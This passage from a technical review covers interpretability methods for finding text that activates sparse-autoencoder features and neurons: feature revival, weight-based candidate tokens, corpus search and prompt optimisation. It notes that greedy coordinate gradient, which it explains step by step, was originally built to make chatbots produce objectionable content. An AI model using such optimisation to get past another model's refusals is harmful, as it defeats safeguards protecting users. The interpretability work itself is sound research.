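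This worked for 491 of the residual features, or 62%, and for 85 of the MLP features, or 9.1%. Of the 576 revived features, 423 (73%) became active on the start token plus one other token, and 70 (12%) on a sentence written by Gemini. These counts and percentages imply a sample of about 1,726 features, rather than the stated 1,850. If half of the 1,850 were residual features, the residual success rate would be 53%.

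One of the revived features is number 64628 in layer 23. Vocabulary projection gave tokens about games and players, and a sentence Gemini wrote about "player agency" and branching narratives activated the feature. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues then steered the feature, the model wrote about game balance and the football game *FIFA 22*. Every step from output effect to description to activating text seems to have worked for this feature.

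In work on SAE training, "reviving" a dead feature means changing its weights during training, for example by resetting them to directions that the SAE reconstructs badly. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines a dead feature as one that never activates on any input, and explains that such a feature is stuck because it gets no training signal through its encoder. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead left the weights unchanged and looked for an input that activates the feature, which can succeed only if the feature isn't dead by that definition.

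### What the revivals are evidence for

Features often appear "dead" only because the sample was too small. Suppose a feature activates once in every 10 million tokens. Neuronpedia's 3.2 million tokens would contain 0.32 activations on average, and the chance of seeing none is $e^{-0.32} \approx 73\%$. Lieberum and colleagues trained even their smallest Gemma SAEs on 4 billion tokens, in which the same feature would activate about 400 times. However, rare activity doesn't prove that the feature represents a rare concept. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which trains SAEs on artificial data, also found that "dead" features still activated occasionally, and took this as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution.

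The results are weaker evidence that a feature's outputs reveal its inputs. According to nostalgebraist, a feature should activate just before the tokens it promotes, as the "the" feature does before " magnetic". Gemini's sentences test this prediction reasonably well because they include the positions before the promoted words. A prompt with only a start token and one promoted token does not test it, because the only earlier position is the start token, which is the same in every prompt. In most of the successes, the feature activates on a token it promotes, which is a different relationship from activating just before one.

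This relationship is likely to be common in Gemma 2 because the model uses the same matrix for input and output tokens. A direction that promotes " goal" therefore also tends to resemble the vector the model uses for " goal" as an input. In the residual stream, that vector is still part of the SAE's input. An MLP layer's output does not contain it directly, which may partly explain why so few MLP features revived. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) likewise treats activations as similar to those for the last token alone, and argues that the most common tokens each get their own feature while rarer ones share a feature with tokens of similar meaning. A feature for a few rare tokens would look dead in a small sample and revive when given one of them.

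The experiment also has no random-token control. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports how many features would have revived if the 400 or so single tokens had come from anywhere in the vocabulary. The rate could be high. If a feature responds to 0.2% of the vocabulary, or about 500 of Gemma's 256,000 tokens, then the chance that at least one of 400 random tokens activates it is

$$1 - 0.998^{400} \approx 55\%.$$

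That is close to the success rate for residual features. A feature with 500 activating tokens would be unlikely to seem dead in ordinary text unless it responded to them only right after the start token. Neuronpedia's sample could easily miss such a feature, because its 25,000 passages contain at most 25,000 different tokens in that position, less than a tenth of the vocabulary.

Unusual activations at the first positions might explain the successes. Many language models have massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few positions, often including the first. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how much of the variance in a middle layer lies along its most dominant direction. In Gemma-2 2B this share was 76.5% over all tokens, 14.9% excluding special tokens such as the start token, and 8.8% when they didn't add a start token.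 So the start token accounts for most of the effect in this model.

Lieberum and colleagues left start tokens out of the SAEs' training data, so training did not constrain how features respond to them. If Gur-Arieh and colleagues counted activations on start tokens, a feature could revive for reasons unrelated to the promoted tokens. They don't mention excluding that position from the experiment, and their test of descriptions takes the maximum over all positions. But such a feature would revive on every prompt that begins with a start token, because the start token can't attend to later tokens and so has the same activations whatever follows. One run on the start token alone would identify these features.

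Activations on the second token are harder to interpret. Delisle and Tan's figures give little reason to expect massive activations there in Gemma-2 2B. But a rare word directly after a start token is an unusual input. It gives the attention layers almost no context, and the SAEs were probably trained on few inputs like it. A feature might go slightly above its threshold on such a prompt and never do so in normal text. Any activation above zero counted as a revival, so the success rates don't distinguish strong activations from marginal ones.

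Running the model on each of the 256,000 vocabulary tokens, preceded by the start token, would settle much of this. It would take 512,000 tokens, a sixth of Neuronpedia's sample, and give every feature's response to every token. This would supply the missing control and, for features that respond to one token, make output effects unnecessary as a guide. For the sentences, one could check how often each feature activates on those that Gemini wrote for other features. If output effects are a real guide to inputs, a feature should activate more often on the sentences written for it.

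### Candidates from the weights alone

One can also look for candidate inputs in the weights that feed a feature, as Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) do in *Circuit Insights* with a method called WeightLens. It works on transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but read the vector going into an MLP layer and predict what the layer will write to the residual stream, rather than reconstructing the vector they read. A transcoder's encoder directions read the stream and its decoder directions write to it, so connections between layers are easy to calculate.

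If an earlier feature $j$ has activation $f_j$ at some position, its direct contribution to the weighted sum of a later feature $i$ at the same position is approximately

$$f_j \,(d_j \cdot e_i).$$

The weights fix the dot product, so only the activation changes with the text. With a dot product of 0.5, an activation of 8 adds 4 to the later feature's sum. The same calculation works for tokens, using the token's vector in place of $d_j$.

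WeightLens goes through the network from the first layer to the last. For each feature, it first compares the encoder direction with the vectors of all input tokens and keeps the outliers, which are at least 4.5 standard deviations from the mean in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and at least 4 in GPT-2. It then compares the encoder direction with the decoder directions of earlier features and adds the token lists of those with unusually strong connections (3 standard deviations). These steps produce many false candidates, so WeightLens finally runs the model on each candidate token by itself and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature. It can add promoted tokens from vocabulary projection to the description, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues treat these as optional because the single-token check can't confirm them.

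Feature 8684 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B shows why the second step is necessary. The feature activates on forms of the word "all". The input tokens with the strongest direct connections to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", the second halves of names, but none of them activates it. It also has a very strong connection from a feature in layer 18, whose own strongest tokens include "All", "all" and "ALL". Golimblevskaia and colleagues found the same connection when they traced the model's computation on the prompt "The team completed all". The layer 20 feature partly depends on an earlier feature to recognise the word, so its direct token connections alone would give the wrong answer.

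The single-token check can also remove a correct candidate. Neuronpedia describes feature 9607 in layer 3, based on text that activates it, as "snippets of python code using matplotlib", a library for drawing charts. WeightLens instead finds the token "receptor", which activates the feature on its own and is common among the feature's top examples in a larger corpus, so the matplotlib description is incomplete. The weights also strongly connect feature 9607 to an earlier feature that activates on "plots" and "plotted", which fits matplotlib code. But neither word activates feature 9607 by itself, so WeightLens discards both. Presumably the feature needs some of the surrounding code as well. A researcher who used only one of the two methods would miss a pattern and have no reason to suspect it existed.

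The check uses very short prompts, so the concerns about the revival experiment also apply here. They could matter more in GPT-2, where Delisle and Tan found that the dominant direction's share of the variance falls from 96.7% to 3.9% when they leave out the first position. A candidate token that is the entire prompt occupies that position. Testing a few tokens unrelated to the feature would show how often the check passes by chance.

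WeightLens found tokens that passed the check for 58.8% of the transcoder features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was highest in the early layers, fell in the middle and partly recovered towards the end. It was very low in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B because most features there respond to specific contexts. In layer 21, many features instead link a word to its usual continuation, such as "apologize" to "for".

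Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared these descriptions with ones based on activating text, using about 250 features per layer of Gemma-2-2B. The WeightLens descriptions were generally better for writing new sentences that activate the feature, but worse on purity, which measures whether the feature activates only on what its description covers. So the tokens that WeightLens finds often do activate the feature but are not the only inputs that do, as in the matplotlib case. Descriptions based on activating text were also poor for the two-thirds of Gemma's features where no token passed, which suggests that many of these features are hard to describe by any current method.

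## Searching a corpus for text that activates a feature

The most common way to find inputs that activate a feature is corpus search, which keeps the passages from a large text collection where the feature is most active. It requires no theory of how a feature's inputs relate to its outputs or weights, and it returns real text with a measured activation, so it is an obvious baseline for trained generators. It is hard to tell what the passages have in common and whether another corpus would have suggested a different pattern.

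### One pass over the corpus

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical corpus search. They ran a language model over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public training corpus, in blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded the SAE features active at each position. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it was active. They marked the activating tokens, listed their activation values and gave the passages to Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote a short description of the feature.

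A single pass over the corpus collects activations for every feature, and few of them need to be stored because most are zero. One of the dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B has about 131,000 features, so 10 million tokens produce about 1.3 trillion activations. But fewer than 60 features are active on a typical token, which leaves at most 600 million numbers to store. Paulo and colleagues put the added cost of the descriptions at $200 per million features.

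The same pass is wasteful for a single feature because nearly all of the text is irrelevant to it. If a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, finding $n$ examples takes about $n/p$ tokens. Finding 40 examples of a feature that activates once in 10 million tokens would take about 400 million tokens, or 40 times the sample that Paulo and colleagues used. To search for a new direction after the pass, a researcher also has to run the model again, unless someone stored the residual stream. With 4,096 dimensions and two bytes per number, storing it for 10 million tokens takes about 82 GB per layer.

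### Which passages to keep

The simplest choice is to keep only the passages with the highest activations, but these can leave out most of what a feature responds to. Suppose a feature responds to two patterns. The corpus contains 1,000 passages with pattern A, whose activations average 10, and 10,000 with pattern B, whose activations average 8. Both sets of activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, about 20 passages with pattern A and 0.26 with pattern B have activations above 12.05. Somebody who read the top 20 passages would probably not see pattern B, although it accounts for 91% of the passages that activate the feature.

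Researchers therefore often sample from the whole range, either at random or by taking equal numbers of passages from several activation bands. Paulo and colleagues compared both schemes with using only the top passages, by asking a second language model to tell activating passages from other text using each description. The median accuracy was 0.74 for both wider samples and 0.72 for the top passages. The test passages came equally from ten activation bands, which favours descriptions of the whole range, so the small difference is weak evidence against using top passages.

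The choice of passages matters more for individual features. For one feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B, the top passages led to a description of buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A sample from the whole range also included "buff" and the television series *Buffy*, and the description's accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For a feature in layer 32, the top passages worked better. They were clearly about food, often leftovers, while the wider sample produced a vague description about prepositions and articles. Accuracy was 0.89 with the top passages and 0.54, close to guessing, with the wider sample.

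Some features have no obvious pattern at any level. In July 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, reported on a feature in a small Pythia model that activated on assorted function words and punctuation. The explainer model found no common pattern until it was also given the tokens that the feature promotes, which were "her", "she" and other female pronouns. Paulo and colleagues found a similar feature in Gemma 2 9B that promotes words about reputation and is active where such words are likely to come next. Both examples fit nostalgebraist's argument that a feature's inputs can look arbitrary until you know how the feature affects the output.

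### One neuron with three meanings

The corpus can matter as much as the sampling scheme. The best-known demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The paper took the model's final-layer vector at the special token that begins each sentence, treated each of the vector's 768 coordinates as a neuron, and ranked about 625,000 sentences from four datasets by how strongly they activated each neuron.

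The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 suggested a clear interpretation in each of three datasets, but the three interpretations were almost unrelated. In a dataset of Quora questions, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events on particular dates, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In a sample of novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

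Even within one dataset, the ranking can't separate the effects of properties that occur together. The top Quora sentences are questions, mention songs, name performers and have titles inside nested quotation marks. Any of these properties might raise the activation. To find out which do, someone would have to edit the sentences one property at a time.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested how common the problem was by showing annotators sets of ten sentences without saying whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. But the top sentences for random directions showed a pattern in 82% of sets, so random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. A clear pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence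 that the model uses a direction for anything in particular.

Their explanation is mostly geometric. BERT gives similar sentences nearby vectors, so those at the far end of any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, and a simple linear classifier could tell them apart. The sentences furthest along a single direction therefore form a different cluster in each dataset. Differences between annotators also contributed, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

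Pooling the datasets would not have solved this. The activation ranges of the top ten sentences overlapped in only 38% of the comparisons between datasets. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one dataset scored below every top sentence from the other, so a pooled ranking would have shown only one of the two patterns.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five activation bands and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single dataset, this held for 23–30% of the pairs of neurons and words. For 1.9% of the pairs, it held in all four datasets. That is a small share, but if the bands were in random order, a word would rise in all four datasets or fall in all four with a probability of only

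$$2 \times \left(\frac{1}{5!}\right)^4 \approx 10^{-8}.$$

The illusion may not carry over to SAE features. A coordinate of BERT's vector has some value on every sentence, so every dataset has ten top-scoring sentences, even if none of them is relevant. An SAE feature may not activate on any text in an irrelevant corpus, so a search may return nothing.

### The same features in four corpora

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, ran this comparison for SAE features in July 2026. They used two models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B, whose SAEs both learned from the Pile. The four corpora were the Pile, the web corpus C4, Wikipedia and code from GitHub, each with 10,000 passages of 32 tokens. They counted a feature as active on a corpus if its highest activation there exceeded a cutoff.

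| Model | Pile | C4 | Wikipedia | Code | All four | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 258 | 236 | 215 | 223 | 190 | 258 |
| Apertus-8B | 244 | 244 | 234 | 221 | 189 | 264 |

More than a quarter of the features that were active in at least one corpus were missing from another. Not all of these are specific to a kind of text, because samples this small also miss rare features by chance. Common features depended much less on the choice of corpus. For Pythia, 121 of the 143 features with at least ten activating passages in some corpus had at least ten in all four. For Apertus, 128 of 130 did.

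Larger samples can also miss features. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in the 131,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B never activated on their 10 million tokens of RedPajama. This fell to 5% when they used blocks of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training the SAE, and to 1% when they kept the short blocks but switched to the Pile, which they consider closer to the training data. So a feature can look dead because the sample is too small, has the wrong kind of text, or provides too little context.

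The corpus also affected how well the descriptions seemed to work. In van der Ben and colleagues' simulation test, a language model predicts the activations from the description, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. On Pythia, the mean score ranged from 0.57 on code to 0.71 on the Pile. In the detection test, the language model only has to pick out activating passages, and the mean score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69.

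These averages hide large changes in individual features' scores between corpora. Van der Ben and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, which would be 1 if every feature kept its score in every corpus. For simulation, the share was 0.03 on Pythia and 0.16 on Apertus, and for detection it was 0.15 and 0.41. The ten features with the best simulation scores on one corpus overlapped with the best ten on another no more than expected by chance. The researchers also compared five sources of variation: the corpus, the random draw of passages, the model that wrote the description, the wording and the SAE architecture. The corpus accounted for 23–60% of the variation from these sources, depending on the model and the test, and the architecture for at most 15%.

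Paulo and colleagues had concluded that the corpus hardly matters for features that do activate, because the median detection score was 0.74 with RedPajama and 0.76 with the Pile. The two results are compatible, since the median can stay nearly the same even when individual features rank differently.

Some of the instability is noise, though. Van der Ben and colleagues also kept the corpus fixed and made five random draws of ten passages from each feature's top 100. The mean simulation score on Pythia was 0.52 for one draw and −0.12 for another. If the draws had been independent across features, differences this large should have averaged out over 239 features. The five means for Apertus also rise and fall in almost the same order as those for Pythia, so the features probably shared something within each draw, such as the ranks of the selected passages. This would exaggerate the effect of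 redrawing. It doesn't explain the results for different corpora, where the means were closer together and the individual features still changed.

The descriptions are perhaps better evidence of what changing the corpus does. Pythia's feature 7223 was described as bacteria and infections on the Pile, diseases on Wikipedia and computer viruses on code, which together suggest a broader pattern than any one corpus would. Other cases look more like BERT's neuron 221. Feature 4081 in Apertus was described as titles and headings on the Pile, passive constructions on Wikipedia and comments in assembly language on code. Two other features, one from each model, were also described as assembly language on the code corpus, although their descriptions on the other corpora had little in common. Presumably assembly code is prominent in that sample and the explainer model described the corpus rather than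 the feature. This problem can't be seen in the scores, because each description was tested on the corpus it came from.

### Turning passages into rules

A free-text description is hard to check because it doesn't specify exactly which texts it covers. One alternative is to summarise the passages as rules that a text either matches or doesn't. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the simplest kind, a list of n-grams (sequences of $n$ consecutive tokens). For each neuron in the lower half of a model, it counts how many different n-grams are needed to cover at least 95% of the neuron's activations. In the largest models, one to five single tokens were enough for a substantial share of neurons. Because the count covers all activations, strong or weak, it avoids the bias of reading only the top passages.

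A list of activating tokens leaves out their context. *N2G* (2023) adds it by trimming each top passage to the part required to activate the neuron, then merges the trimmed passages into a tree. The first level contains the activating tokens, and the branches below each token contain the contexts in which it activates the neuron. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) makes these trees searchable, so one can look for a neuron that activates on "everyone" when "except" is in the context. The same search over raw passages would be nearly useless, because they contain so many words that have no effect on the neuron.

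Cutting and editing passages also helps separate the property that activates a feature from others that tend to occur with it. EleutherAI looked for features with at most 20 different tokens among the top 80% of their activations, then placed each of these tokens in a string with 19 random ones. If the feature still activates, the token alone is enough, and whatever else the original passages had in common was not needed to activate it. Many features in the early layers of GPT-2 passed this test.

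Token patterns can't express a category such as colours without listing every colour. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) designed a small language that can express categories directly. It is modelled on the regular expressions that programmers use to search text. A *symbol* matches an exact string, a *lexeme* matches any form of a word, and a *field* matches anything in a category. A pattern can combine these in sequence, offer alternatives, make a part optional or require a topic. For example, `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` matches a political title followed by a surname.

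In tests on GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, these expressions were about as accurate as free text and shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 139 for one standard method and 55 for another. They were also more consistent. When Boggust and colleagues described the same feature from different samples of its passages, the expressions were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the two free-text methods. This comparison somewhat understates the consistency of free text, because two differently worded descriptions can mean the same thing. But identical labels let a researcher find duplicate features by matching strings. For example, two Gemma features in different layers both received `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, whereas their free-text labels differed.

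The short form can omit context that affects activation. One feature responded to days of the week in full sentences, but its expression was just `[:field days of the week:]`. Several participants in a user study therefore wrote only "Monday", which activated the feature weakly. The free-text label mentioned "specific events" and led people to write longer phrases, which activated it more strongly. A person or a language model must also still decide whether a word belongs to a field, so these rules are less exact than they look.

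Rules that summarise retrieved passages have the same blind spots as the search, and one of these is whatever switches a feature off. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, avoided this by extracting rules from the weights of GPT-2's attention heads, each of which copies information from earlier tokens. Before the SAE's threshold, the activation of a feature on a head's output is roughly

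$$\sum_i a_i\, s_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the share of attention that goes to token $i$, and $s_i$ is how far that token pushes the feature up or down. Most of the rules they extracted are n-grams with a gap, such as "If … then". But the shares add up to 1, so tokens compete for attention. Take a feature for predicting "English" after "speaks". If "Vancouver" has a score of 5 and receives 80% of the attention, it contributes 4. If "Montreal", with a score of −3, is also in the text and takes 60%, leaving 30% for "Vancouver", the total is $1.5 - 1.8 = -0.3$ and the feature stays off.

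A reader of the top passages would see Canadian cities followed by "speaks" and have no reason to suspect an exception for Montreal, because the texts that show it rank at the bottom, among the irrelevant ones. Friedman and colleagues found such suppressing tokens for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer alone. They also found a few features that depend on whether one word occurs more often than another, which is also hard to notice from examples.

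## Optimising a prompt to activate a feature

Prompt optimisation starts from an arbitrary string and changes it step by step to increase the feature's activation. Unlike corpus search, which can only return text that somebody has written and collected, it can find inputs that no corpus contains. It can also change one part of an input while leaving the rest alone. However, the result may not look like text that a person would write, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

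### Gradient ascent on images

The method comes from work on vision models. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, credit Erhan, Bengio and others with introducing it under the name activation maximisation. The network's weights stay fixed while the image $x$ changes in small steps:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \epsilon\, \frac{\partial f(x_k)}{\partial x_k}$$

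The derivative has one number for each colour value of each pixel, and the number is positive if raising that value would raise the activation. The constant $\epsilon$ sets the step size. For a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, each step adjusts about 155,000 values.

Optimisation alone mostly produces noise. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a random image and maximised a classifier's output for "bell pepper", the classifier labelled the result a bell pepper, but no person would recognise one in it. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) think the network's architecture is part of the cause. Layers that shrink the image by skipping or pooling pixels leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which then appears in the optimised image.

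"Feature Visualization" groups the remedies into three families. Frequency penalties reduce the image's score when neighbouring pixels differ, or blur the image at every step, which also removes genuine edges. Random transformations shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that a pattern can't depend on the exact position of its pixels. Learned priors restrict the search to images that are realistic according to a generative model. These give the most natural pictures, but make it hard to tell what came from the network under study and what came from the prior. Using a very strong prior is close to searching a dataset, so it brings back the misleading correlations of corpus search.

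The older remedies are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines pixel penalties with random transformations to visualise SAE features in a vision model. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the transformations from *Feature Visualization* because plain gradient ascent still often produces high-frequency artefacts.

Researchers have since proved that optimised images can misrepresent what a unit does, but even an accurate one may show only part of what a neuron responds to. Olah and colleagues optimised an image for one neuron, and it resembled the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. They then optimised several images together, adding a reward for differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes, but they all had the texture of fur. This texture also fitted the dataset images that activated the neuron better, since they included a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

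### Why text is harder

Tokens are discrete, so gradient ascent can't change them in small steps as it can change pixels. It can change the token vectors instead, but the optimised vectors don't correspond to any token. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) notes that replacing them with the nearest real tokens can bring the activation back down. It also reports that earlier attempts to make the choice of token continuous failed on BERT and had moderate success on smaller models.

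The alternative is to search over tokens directly, but there are too many possible changes to try them all. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so a ten-token prompt has about 2.56 million variants that differ in a single token, and measuring the feature's activation on each one requires running the model. The search methods below try only a few variants, and differ mainly in which ones they try.

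### Greedy coordinate gradient

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the gradient to shortlist candidate token replacements. Zou and colleagues developed it in 2023 to find prompts that make chatbots produce objectionable content, but it can optimise any quantity with a derivative, including a feature's activation.

The trick is to write each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position of that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the one-hot vector by the model's embedding matrix gives the token's usual vector, so the model's output is unchanged. But the activation now has a derivative with respect to every entry, including the entries for tokens that aren't in the prompt. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the activation with respect to the token vector at position $j$, and $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the vectors of tokens $a$ and $b$, the estimated effect of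 replacing $a$ with $b$ is

$$\Delta f \approx (E_b - E_a) \cdot g_j.$$

One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for all 2.56 million variants. GCG then proceeds as follows:

1. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the highest estimates, for example the top 512.
2. Make a batch of candidate prompts, each with a random position changed to a random token from its shortlist.
3. Run the model on every candidate and measure the real activation.
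4. Keep the best candidate, calculate new gradients and repeat.

The measurement in step 3 is necessary because the estimate assumes that the activation changes linearly between the two token vectors. That is reasonable for a tiny change to a pixel, but swapping a token is a much larger change, which can shift attention patterns and switch neurons on or off. An inactive SAE feature has zero gradient for every token, so until the feature becomes active, the search has to use $z_i$, the weighted sum before the threshold is applied.

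### Beam search

Beam search needs no gradient. BEAST (Sadasivan et al., 2024) keeps $k_1$ prompts and samples $k_2$ possible next tokens for each from the model's own predictions. It then measures the $k_1 k_2$ extended prompts, keeps the best $k_1$, and repeats. With 128 prompts and 32 extensions each, it measures 4,096 candidates for every token it adds. The search is fast because the model run that measures a candidate also produces the predictions for extending it. The text should be fairly natural because every token was a plausible continuation.

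Beam search's weakness is that it can only add tokens to the end of a prompt. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) gives the hypothetical case of a feature that activates only on the token "foo". If the search scores a prompt by the activation at its last token, it has to add "foo" in every round to keep the score up, and ends with "foo foo foo". A better prompt might keep one "foo" at the end and improve the words before it, but beam search can't change those words once it has added them.

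### Evolutionary prompt optimisation

GCG tends to produce gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and fragments of words. Evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), the method that Thompson and colleagues introduced, adds a penalty for improbable text. For a prompt $t$ with $n$ tokens, it maximises

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\, H(t), \qquad H(t) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

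where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. $H$ is the average cross-entropy per token, so fluent text has a low value, and $\lambda$ sets how much fluency counts. In the Pile, passages of 12 tokens have a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1.

For example, suppose prompt A has an activation of 40 and a cross-entropy of 9, which is far outside the normal range, and prompt B has an activation of 28 and a cross-entropy of 3. Their scores are $40 - 9\lambda$ and $28 - 3\lambda$, which are equal at $\lambda = 2$. A scores higher when $\lambda$ is below 2 (31 against 25 at $\lambda = 1$), and B scores higher when it is above 2 (19 against 13 at $\lambda = 3$).

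Nobody knows in advance which $\lambda$ will suit a feature, so EPO uses several at once. Thompson and colleagues kept one 12-token prompt for each of eight values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10. In every round, each prompt produced 32 variants by GCG's method of shortlisting and swapping tokens, and EPO kept the best of the 256 variants for each $\lambda$. The resulting prompts range from fluent text with modest activations to gibberish with high activations. GCG is the special case with one prompt and $\lambda = 0$.

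Maximising a weighted score can still miss useful compromises. Suppose that prompt C has an activation of 33 and a cross-entropy of 7. Neither A nor B is better than C on both measures, but A scores higher than C whenever $\lambda$ is below 3.5, and B scores higher than C whenever $\lambda$ is above 1.25. These ranges cover every value of $\lambda$, so C never has the highest score.

The penalty also has a theoretical interpretation. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask which distribution of images stays as close as possible to natural images, whose distribution is $p(x)$, while reaching a required average activation. The answer is proportional to

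$$p(x)\, e^{\beta f(x)},$$

where $\beta$ depends on the required activation. EPO's penalty has the same form. The cross-entropy $H(t)$ is $-\ln p(t)/n$, so maximising $L_\lambda$ is the same as maximising $p(t)\,e^{\beta f(t)}$ with $\beta = n/\lambda$. But EPO looks for the peak of this distribution, and Zhou and colleagues object to the same thing in regularised image optimisation, because a peak need not resemble a typical sample. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, although almost every real sequence has a good number of tails. They prefer to draw samples, which for images they do with a diffusion model.

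### What optimisation found for one neuron

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. Nearly all prompts with an activation above 5 contained a phrase used to introduce examples, such as "for example", "i.e.", "so if" or the Spanish "ejemplo". A corpus search would have found many of these. EPO also found the misspelling "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie example, if", which suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. For prompts with a cross-entropy around 4, the best activations were 1 to 1.5 higher than those from a search of 500 million tokens of the Pile.

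The description "phrases that introduce examples" fits only the neuron's highest activations, since many unrelated prompts gave activations up to 5. For neuron 1000 in layer 3, even the highest activations came from a mix of words for components, numbered list items and "depending", and the researchers could not work out what these had in common.

Another test used 50 random directions in each of seven layers. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO reached higher values than a search of 100 million tokens of the Pile. Counting only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, roughly the range of ordinary text, the corpus search did slightly better. So for these directions, EPO's advantage came from prompts unlike ordinary text. Such prompts are useful for learning how the model reacts to strange inputs, but less useful for learning what activates a direction in normal use.

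### ADAPT

Gradient-based searches often get stuck at a prompt that no single swap improves, even though much better prompts exist. EPO partly remedies this by picking a random $\lambda$ every 30 rounds, keeping only the best prompt for that value and rebuilding the population from it. Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT to explore more widely by combining beam search with gradient-guided swaps.

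ADAPT starts with beam search in three separate groups and can insert tokens in the middle of a prompt as well as at the end. It then revises the best prompts over 25 rounds. In each round, it chooses at random between GCG's swaps and swaps that use tokens to which the model assigns high probability at that position. ADAPT compares prompts mainly within their own group and reserves two places for each group, which stops variants of one early success from displacing the rest. A fluency penalty starts small and grows over the run.

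The test used 486 SAE features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, chosen to vary in how often they activate, how many different tokens they respond to, and whether they are active on single words or whole passages. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features, beam search on 84.0%, and EPO on 78.6%. GCG did better than beam search in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. The two methods often failed on different features, which probably explains much of the benefit of combining them. Cardoso and colleagues didn't test ADAPT with one component removed at a time, so the contribution of each component is unknown.

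These percentages give the share of features on which ADAPT did better, but not how much better it did or how often either method succeeded. The comparison also disadvantages EPO because it counts only activation, while EPO optimises for both activation and fluency.

The objective can also combine features. Cardoso and colleagues optimised prompts to activate two features at once, one that responds to Marvel films and one that responds to magnets. The result included the words "Stark magnet", after Marvel's Tony Stark. A corpus might contain very few passages that activate both features.

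Each run took about 80 seconds on one GPU. At that rate, covering all 16,384 features in one of these SAEs would take about 15 days, whereas corpus search covers them all in one pass.

### Noisy gradients and unlucky runs

GCG relies on the gradient to shortlist promising tokens, so Cardoso and colleagues tested how well the gradient ranks them. For 50 features, they took prompts from earlier runs and made new variants, half using tokens from GCG's shortlist and half using tokens sampled from the model's predictions. Within the shortlist, a higher-ranked token was hardly more likely to raise the activation than a lower-ranked one. The largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks, so the gradient is useful for finding an occasional big gain. But it also ranked many good tokens near the bottom, mostly punctuation and formatting, which may be why ADAPT benefits from a second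 source of candidates.

GCG's results also depend partly on chance. The researchers chose 50 features from the last three layers, favouring ones that GCG had found hard, and ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts. The median gap between the best and worst runs from the same prompt was 20% of the feature's highest activation in a corpus. Starting from model-written text gave a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases.

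These figures are for GCG on mostly difficult features, and don't show how much ADAPT's results vary. EPO's results can vary a great deal. In the 60 runs on the "example" neuron, which started from different prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. The pattern appears only at activations above 5, so the worst run alone would have missed it. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no activating text exists. If a single run has a 30% chance of finding the pattern, six independent runs have a $1 - 0.7^6 \approx 88\%$ chance of finding it at least once.

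### Does the prompt need to be fluent?

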